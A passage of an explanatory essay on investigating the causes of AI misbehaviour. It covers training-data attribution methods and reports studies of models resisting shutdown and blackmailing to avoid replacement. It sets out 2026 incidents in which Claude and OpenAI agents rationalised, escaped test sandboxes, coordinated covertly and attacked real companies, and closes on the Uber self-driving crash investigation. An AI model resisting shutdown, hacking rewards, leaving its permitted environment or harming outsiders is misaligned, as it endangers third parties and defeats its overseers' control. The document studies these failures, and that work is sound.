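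The two explanations can both be partly right. Clearer wording nearly ended the resistance in the same model, so the wording was a cause. Something about the trained models was also a cause, because the rate of resistance ranged from 0% in GPT-5 to 72% in Grok 4 under the same wording. Resistance required both causes, just as the cold-store robot often broke crates only when two faults occurred together. Finding out where a model's tendency to protect its task came from would require changing its training.

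Thorstad draws a narrower conclusion from Palisade's figures. Most of the resistance that occurred despite an explicit instruction came from one of thirteen models, in a single task with nothing important at stake. The results show that instructions about shutdown should be clear and give reasons, but Thorstad thinks they are weak evidence of what a model would do in a catastrophe.

Ambiguity cannot fully explain the blackmail. In Anthropic's original study, most models still blackmailed when they had no explicit goal and the threat of replacement was their only conflict with the company. Some models' outputs expressed distrust of the supervisor or the description of the new model, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of motives.

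### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An investigator could try to find the particular training examples behind a behaviour, which is called *training-data attribution*, rather than guess which kind of text to remove. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but a language model has far too many examples to repeat this for each one.

An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average error, or *loss*, on $N$ examples. Now add an example $z$ with a small weight $\epsilon$. The influence of $z$ on some measure $f$ of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a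 particular answer, is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$$

The last term describes how the loss on $z$ changes as each weight changes. The *Hessian*, $H$, describes how sharply the average loss curves around $\theta^\star$, and its inverse converts the last term into a shift of the weights. The first term converts that shift into a change in behaviour. Multiplying the result by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding one copy of the example, and by $-1/N$ the effect of removing one.

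For example, suppose a model with a single weight $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ learns the average of nine numbers, which is 10. For a new number, 20, the last term is −10 and $H$ is 1, so the influence on the weight is 10. Dividing by nine gives a predicted rise of 1.11. The average of all ten numbers is 11, so the actual rise is 1. The formula is a linear approximation around the current model, so it works best for small changes.

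For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated it by treating the network's layers as independent and replacing each layer's part of $H$ with two much smaller matrices. They also had to calculate a gradient for every training passage they considered, so they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

One of their tests concerned an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found came from a story in which an AI called Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay, which seems to support Anthropic's theory about fictional AIs. The next passage, about a man close to death in a desert, and another about daily life with chronic illness fit the rival theory that models draw on stories about people. In a model with 810 million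 parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal.

An example can have a high influence score without having taught the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by removing every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, from the training text of small language models and retraining them. They compared models trained with and without those sentences to confirm that the sentences had taught the pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions gave them high scores. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but many did not contain the pattern or fact itself.

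The formula also has theoretical weaknesses. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens in large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of removing one example varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If thousands of stories portray scheming AIs, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even if together they shaped the model.

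### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning breaks a further assumption, that the training data are fixed. An agent learns from its own actions, so each experience changes the policy, and the changed policy then produces different experiences. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided the problem by studying one round of training at a time. Within a round, the agent has already collected its experiences and only the weights change. Each recorded step $z_i$ gets the score

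$$I_i=\sum_{j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_j,z_i)$$

where the sum runs over the updates that used the step, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective, and $f$ measures either the probability of a chosen action or the agent's expected return. A positive score means that learning from the step pushed $f$ upwards. The method needs no Hessian, which makes it much cheaper.

During training, the algorithm estimates how much better each action was than the agent's usual behaviour. For the most harmful steps, this estimate was badly wrong and often had the wrong sign. In a simple maze, for instance, the agent got credit for moving away from the goal. In such a case, the reward and the environment could both be sound, and the fault would lie in the algorithm's estimates. Removing the harmful steps made learning faster.

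A single round can give a misleading picture. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effect of an experience through later rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some steps that steadied the craft looked harmful at first but improved the final policy. Their method tracks $\Delta$, the change in the weights caused by removing one experience, from each update $j$ to the next in round $t$:

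$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The term with $A$ carries the change forward through later weight updates. The term with $B$ accounts for the different experiences the changed policy would then collect.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of experiences, retrained the agent and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.19 in one simulated robot and 0.22 in another, where 1 would be perfect. A simpler method that ignored these later effects had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the $B$ term made almost no difference, though this check covered only two rounds of training. Scores that predict this weakly may help a developer filter large amounts of data, but they are poor grounds for blaming a single experience.

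### Data that were never there

Anthropic's preferred explanation of the blackmail is partly that Claude's training data lacked certain examples, and a ranking of training examples cannot include missing ones. Applied to Claude 4, a ranking might have listed stories about rebellious computers or desperate employees, but it would not have listed the conversations about ethical dilemmas that were missing from the training data. A developer who relied on the ranking might have deleted the stories, although adding good examples worked much better than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

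The formula estimates the effect of adding an example to the training set, so it can score examples that aren't already there. Anthropic could have written a few conversations of each kind and compared their predicted effects on blackmail before training on any of them. But someone would first have had to think of testing advice to users, which bears little resemblance to the behaviour it prevented. The estimate also holds only for small changes to the weights, and training on millions of tokens of a new kind of text might change them a great deal, so Anthropic would still have had to train on the new data and test the model.

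## Claude's break-ins during security tests

The supervisor Claude blackmailed existed only in invented emails, but in 2026 four Claude models attacked real organisations during tests that Anthropic had intended as pure simulations. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, but in September it concluded that the models were also at fault.

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, built the exercises, and the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in the exercise were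 online. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic began looking for such incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In September, it added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

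| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine after losing its target | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | It lost access (in the run studied most closely) |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
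| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a third party's systems after its target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### Two verdicts on the same runs

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its main reason was that the models had read, incorrectly, that they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. Good exercises contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not have been a clear warning. Anthropic also noted that the models had pursued only the task it gave them, and that the newest of the three had stopped on its own.

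The September assessment kept the misconfiguration as a cause and added two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had written.

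Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it calls the configuration error their proximate cause. Under NASA's definition, the proximate cause would be the model's attack, and the open connection would be an earlier cause. Either way, closing the connection would have prevented the harm. The dispute is about whether a better-behaved model would have done the same things in the same faulty environment.

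Anthropic used four methods to find out. It studied the first three incidents closely but has made only a preliminary assessment of the incident involving Opus 4.6.

### What the models wrote

Investigators started with each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes between actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that one website's defences against bots suggested it was on the real internet. It next wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It hardly reconsidered that conclusion afterwards. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

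To check whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of these results as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

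The comparison is not quite fair to the original model, because Anthropic asked only the copies whether the evidence was real. But even among the actions where the original took a position on that question, it called the evidence real in only about 1.5%.

The copies also lacked the prompt, which gave the original a good reason to expect a simulation. How much that excuses can be estimated with Bayes' rule:

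$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid\text{real})}{P(e_i\mid\text{simulated})}$$

The formula treats the observations $e_i$ as independent. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After six observations the odds still favour a simulation, by 99 to 64, but after seven they favour the real internet, by 128 to 99. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so the prompt is a much better excuse for its early mistakes than for its later ones.

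A defender of the first verdict could reply that each observation should count for little, because a good simulation would produce nearly the same ones. That is reasonable for a convincing copy of one company's network, but much less so for a run that also involved email providers, payment services and unrelated security companies.

The research model is a fairer comparison because it set out to test whether its internet was real. It used roughly 50,000 tokens on the question and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, whereas the model had classified 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous in its own reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

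Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning plainly described a real website with real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site. The early version of Opus 4.6 also treated its targets as part of the exercise. It never suggested that they were simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that they might belong to an unrelated third party.

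A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of what it noticed, but weaker evidence of why it acted. A model does not always write down what influences it, and a reason it gives just before acting may be an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which is equally consistent with an honest mistake and with a belief it adopted because it justified the action.

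### What they answered when questioned

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at various points, inserted a question and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

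The model had not found good evidence of a simulation in the meantime. The figure also jumped back to about 40% after the second of two *compactions*, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. Compaction adds no new facts about the world, so the model's answers evidently depended on how much of its earlier reasoning remained in its context.

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when the question described the reply as a private note (27% of answers) than when it didn't (13%). When the model did admit possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when asked why it was continuing.

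These contradictions show that at least some of the answers were not honest reports of a settled belief, but not which ones. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Opus 4.7 answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When given three descriptions of the target, it assigned an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

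When Anthropic asked who exactly had granted permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none. This follow-up was leading because it also asked what the model should do if it could not name a specific grant of permission. The answers are therefore good evidence that the model could recognise the problem once someone raised it, but not that it had known all along. When Anthropic replayed key moments without asking anything, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

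The research model admitted bias most readily. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it went on to conclude that the environment was real after all. But a model that readily agrees with criticism might also admit to faults it does not have, so an admission under questioning needs support from another method.

### Signals inside the network

Two interpretability tools provided evidence that did not depend on what the models wrote. A *natural language autoencoder* describes the activity inside a network in a paragraph of text. The *template lens* measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

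Anthropic examined 234 actions where Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Neither kind of doubt appeared in the text itself.

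The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, so the 19% would be more convincing if compared with the rate for a run that really was simulated. The difference in the template lens is small. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" are also ambiguous, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. The tool may have described that text correctly without revealing a hidden motive.

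Anthropic also looked for such descriptions in the research model's answers. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. This is the right kind of comparison, but at a rate of 10 in 210, even a set of 15 answers would contain no such sign about half the time. Anthropic treats the interpretability results as weak support for its other findings, which seems right.

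### Changing the evidence and the instructions

The other methods observe a model or ask it questions. Resampling edited transcripts is an intervention, so it tests causes more directly.

Mythos 5's attack does not seem to have resulted from a mistaken belief, since better evidence did not make it less likely. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding technical details that pointed to the real internet. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as before. Adding details that pointed to a simulation also made no significant difference to its actions.

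Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from continuing with its original plan. When a line in the output said that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The false belief was therefore part of the cause, as Anthropic had said in July, but so was the model's response to doubt. One way to reconcile the results is to suppose that the model acts whenever

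$$p\,h<b$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the target being real, $h$ is the weight it puts on harming a real target, and $b$ is the value it puts on progress with the task. Evidence that raises $p$ from 1% to 10% could make the model mention the possibility far more often without changing its decision. Certainty would change it. A model like this does care about real harm, but too little to stop while any doubt remains, and that is a fair description of recklessness.

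Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so Anthropic tested how permission, as well as realism, affected its behavior. The table shows how often the model acted against the company after each addition to the transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
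| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice prevented most of the attacks and nearly all the damaging ones. The percentages fit samples of 48 replays each. If that is the sample size, a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce the zero in the last row. But the difference between the realism and permission rows is large, which suggests that the model's specific fault was not checking whose system it was.

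For the research model, the most informative change was when Anthropic edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had vanished. Once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, however, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

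The missing exit, which was part of the environment, was therefore a cause of this incident. The early Opus 4.6 run supports this. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. The model is still at fault for continuing to attack strangers, but a working exit would probably have ended the run before it reached them.

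Resampling also undermined one of the main arguments for the July verdict. The research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign. Replayed from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it a separate 5.5% chance, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time, since

$$1-(1-0.055)^{10}\approx0.43$$

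If its decisions were strongly correlated, a run that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In both cases, the single recorded run made the model look more cautious than it was.

A later experiment casts doubt on Anthropic's view in July that the attacks would probably not have happened if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's run. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since reading the reminder. A rule at the start of a run lasting many hours might have lost its effect in the same way, although it might also have kept the model from moving toward an attack in the first place.

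Edited transcripts have their own weaknesses. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, and the inserted evidence may have looked unnatural. The runs already contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

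Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For the narrower purpose of finding causes, the edited transcripts deserve more weight, because they exposed what was wrong with the July verdict, which the models' own accounts had supported.

### Other models in the same position

Some outside observers still emphasize the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the same partner built all four tests, and concludes that the problem lay in the evaluation supply chain and not in four separate model failures. The shared supplier explains why four models had the opportunity to break in. It may also explain what they did, but that depends on how other models would have behaved in the same tests.

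Anthropic tested this by giving other Claude models the transcript up to a harmful decision and sampling their next turn. The table shows the approximate share of samples in which the model did not go ahead.

| Model making the decision | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
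| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The environment and the history were the same for every model, so the differences come from the policies. Mythos 5.1 usually held back in all three situations, so the faulty set-up did not make an attack inevitable. Newer models were not always safer, since the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time in the research model's run, where Opus 5 almost never did.

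The comparison is somewhat biased against the models from the incidents. Anthropic studied these runs because they went badly, so they probably contain histories that were especially likely to lead the model that produced them to misbehave. A single turn is also weak evidence of what a model would do over many hours.

Anthropic therefore built new exercises on a simulated internet, each with a stated scope and no solution within it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Stating the scope did not prevent this, which is another reason to doubt that a clearer prompt would have been enough. But an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake, this time correctly.

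In a second set of tasks, which a model could finish only by probing or leaving its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these exercises, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate in this set, at 70%, according to Anthropic's own figures. Mythos 5 stands out most clearly in the exercises modelled on its own incident.

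Another case counts against a purely environmental explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no accidental connection was to blame. Anthropic had not yet analysed that run when it published its September assessment.

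### The search for a cause in training

The policies were partly at fault, so Anthropic looked for the cause in training. It focused on biased reasoning and scored its models from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) in 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke such reasoning. Most models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

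Mythos 5 therefore did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on this test, although it was almost four times as likely to do something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag exercises (82% against 21%). Biased reasoning, as this test measures it, cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved differently. Its greater willingness to act may matter more than how it interprets the evidence.

Anthropic then searched the reinforcement learning records and found that biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. A classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones, while the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 stayed at around 2.5%. The most common form was an argument that the tests would not check something.

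The search did find flawed tasks, including some that involved operating a mock website or application where the intended solution was unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or resetting other accounts, and justified this by saying that nothing was real. This happened in about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Within that type of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the tasks.

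A falling rate is evidence against a reward that strongly encourages the habit, but it doesn't rule out the flawed tasks as a cause, because they could have sustained a habit that would otherwise have disappeared. Testing that would require retraining the model without those tasks, and Anthropic does not report having done so.

Anthropic also suggests that, because many of its training tasks are simulations, the model may have learned to assume it is in one when unsure. The problem resembles CoinRun's. The assumption was correct in those tasks, so careless behaviour never caused real harm, and the tasks could not teach the model to distinguish caution that matters from caution that only reduces reward.

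The clearest lead was a few training tasks that Anthropic had left out of Mythos 5. These tasks taught a model to respect limits, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

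To measure the effects such tasks could have, Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider set of them.

| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midway checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The added tasks improved the mean by 1.3 points over the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the early tasks a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misbehaviour.

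That is plausible, but the experiment does not quite test it. The new set was broader than the one Anthropic had left out, so the omission could have had a smaller effect. As with the blackmail, a remedy can also work without addressing the original cause. The two early versions of Mythos 5 also differed in their rewards, because only the one Anthropic released had been trained with a reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That training might make a model less likely to stop and ask whether a target is in scope. Separating the effects of the two changes would require testing all four combinations, as with the cold-store robot.

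Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause. There may instead be several partial causes, since the incidents involved four models from different training runs and the models went wrong in different ways.

### A model trained to seek reward

Anthropic suspects that the main reason for the differences between its models is *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A model that learns to do this may go on to *reward-seeking*, OpenAI's term for forming beliefs about what the grader rewards and adapting behaviour to them.

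In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then tested it in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The model could get the flag only by attacking a simulated outside company. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness to attack rather than skill.

The altered model attacked in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%). Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. The experiment changed the model's training, so this is good evidence that learning to hack rewards can lead a model to attack outsiders.

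It is much weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which was among the eight that never attacked. If reward hacking had produced the same disposition in Mythos 5, it would probably have attacked at least sometimes in this test too. Its training may have had a milder effect that shows up only in longer or more ambiguous tasks, but Anthropic would have to retrain it without the exploitable tasks to find out.

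### OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident

A larger incident, which OpenAI explained differently, prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but many of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, exploited security flaws to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. Claude had instead reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open.

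OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. An internal research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training then reinforced them.

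Anthropic looked for this pattern in its own records and did not find it. The pattern makes a training cause more likely, though OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". But a model that grows more capable during training will find more ways to cheat, so some increase could occur even if the reward for cheating stayed the same.

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

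$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx47$$

Tasks that no model had solved may still be solvable, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. Even so, the difference is so large that the choice of tasks very likely contributed. The research model and Opus 4.6 also started looking elsewhere after they could no longer succeed inside their exercises.

The problem began well before the July tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a training task on 8 May was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get round the restriction. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. By the end of May, agents had internet access. The internal research model trained during this period.

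Before the report appeared, Willison (2026) suspected that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model, when success earns reward, and not only in later tests of a finished one. If so, faults in the training environment first made cheating possible and then reinforced it, much as the broken practice shops taught web agents bad habits.

OpenAI also missed chances to interrupt the process. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI closed some of the routes and resumed testing without recognising how much the agents had been communicating.

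### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the incident. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

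Wijk and colleagues emphasize a different motive from OpenAI, which calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. They found that the agents soon had a way to produce the flags, and so were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. From public material about ExploitGym, the agents had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. OpenAI's own version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Like Claude, the agents acted on a false belief about their environment, but such a belief doesn't explain why Claude or the agents were willing to harm outsiders.

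The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that only OpenAI's report covers the whole period. The investigators could not examine the May and June training in which the behaviour seems to have begun. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

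OpenAI (2026) says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also ruled out the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's verdict. Investigators could read the agents' transcripts, but they could not edit one and see whether the main model would have acted differently.

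Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. By late November 2026, METR's list of updates included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but no findings about the four break-ins. The list also leaves out the joint Hugging Face report, so it is weak evidence that METR had published no findings about the break-ins.

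The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR sees two central questions for such an investigation: which motives drove the misbehaviour, and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Anthropic has released Mythos 5's transcript, so anyone can check how the model interpreted that run. Checking whether the omitted alignment tasks or the flawed websites produced the behaviour would require access to the training itself and enough computing power to rerun parts of it.

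## The fatal Uber test-car crash and independent investigation

METR can examine Anthropic's break-ins because Anthropic agreed to let it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent US federal agency, investigates serious transport accidents under its own legal authority. It investigated the first crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV struck and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with an automated driving system that it was still developing, and the system was in control. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash, mostly from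 the car's own data.

### The last six seconds

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. The table shows how its classification of her changed. The first entry comes from radar and the others from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
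| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

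The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history.

The system could have predicted her crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It also wasn't designed to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. The system's unstable classification of her and its discarding of her past positions each made the other more harmful.

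### The delay before braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

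A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and already slowing slightly for a turn. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up to 5 m/s³. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, its speed after $t$ seconds would have been

$$v(t)=v_0-a_0t-\tfrac12 jt^2$$

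until braking reached its maximum. Here $v_0$ is 19.3 m/s, $a_0$ is the existing deceleration of 1.2 m/s², and $j$ is 5 m/s³. The car would still have reached the point of impact at about 30 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the speed to about 22 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved much more in combination with the higher limit.

Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the board's first findings, including Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report is more exact. It shows that the system could brake fairly hard in an emergency, but only after the delay and only if braking could prevent the crash altogether.

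### The brakes Uber had switched off

The Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Slowing even slightly often gave her time to get clear.

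Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But an independent British organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the situation on a test track with a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the new version combined changes to the path prediction, the handling of past positions and the braking rules. Uber made these changes after studying this crash, so the simulation doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere.

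### The operator and the company

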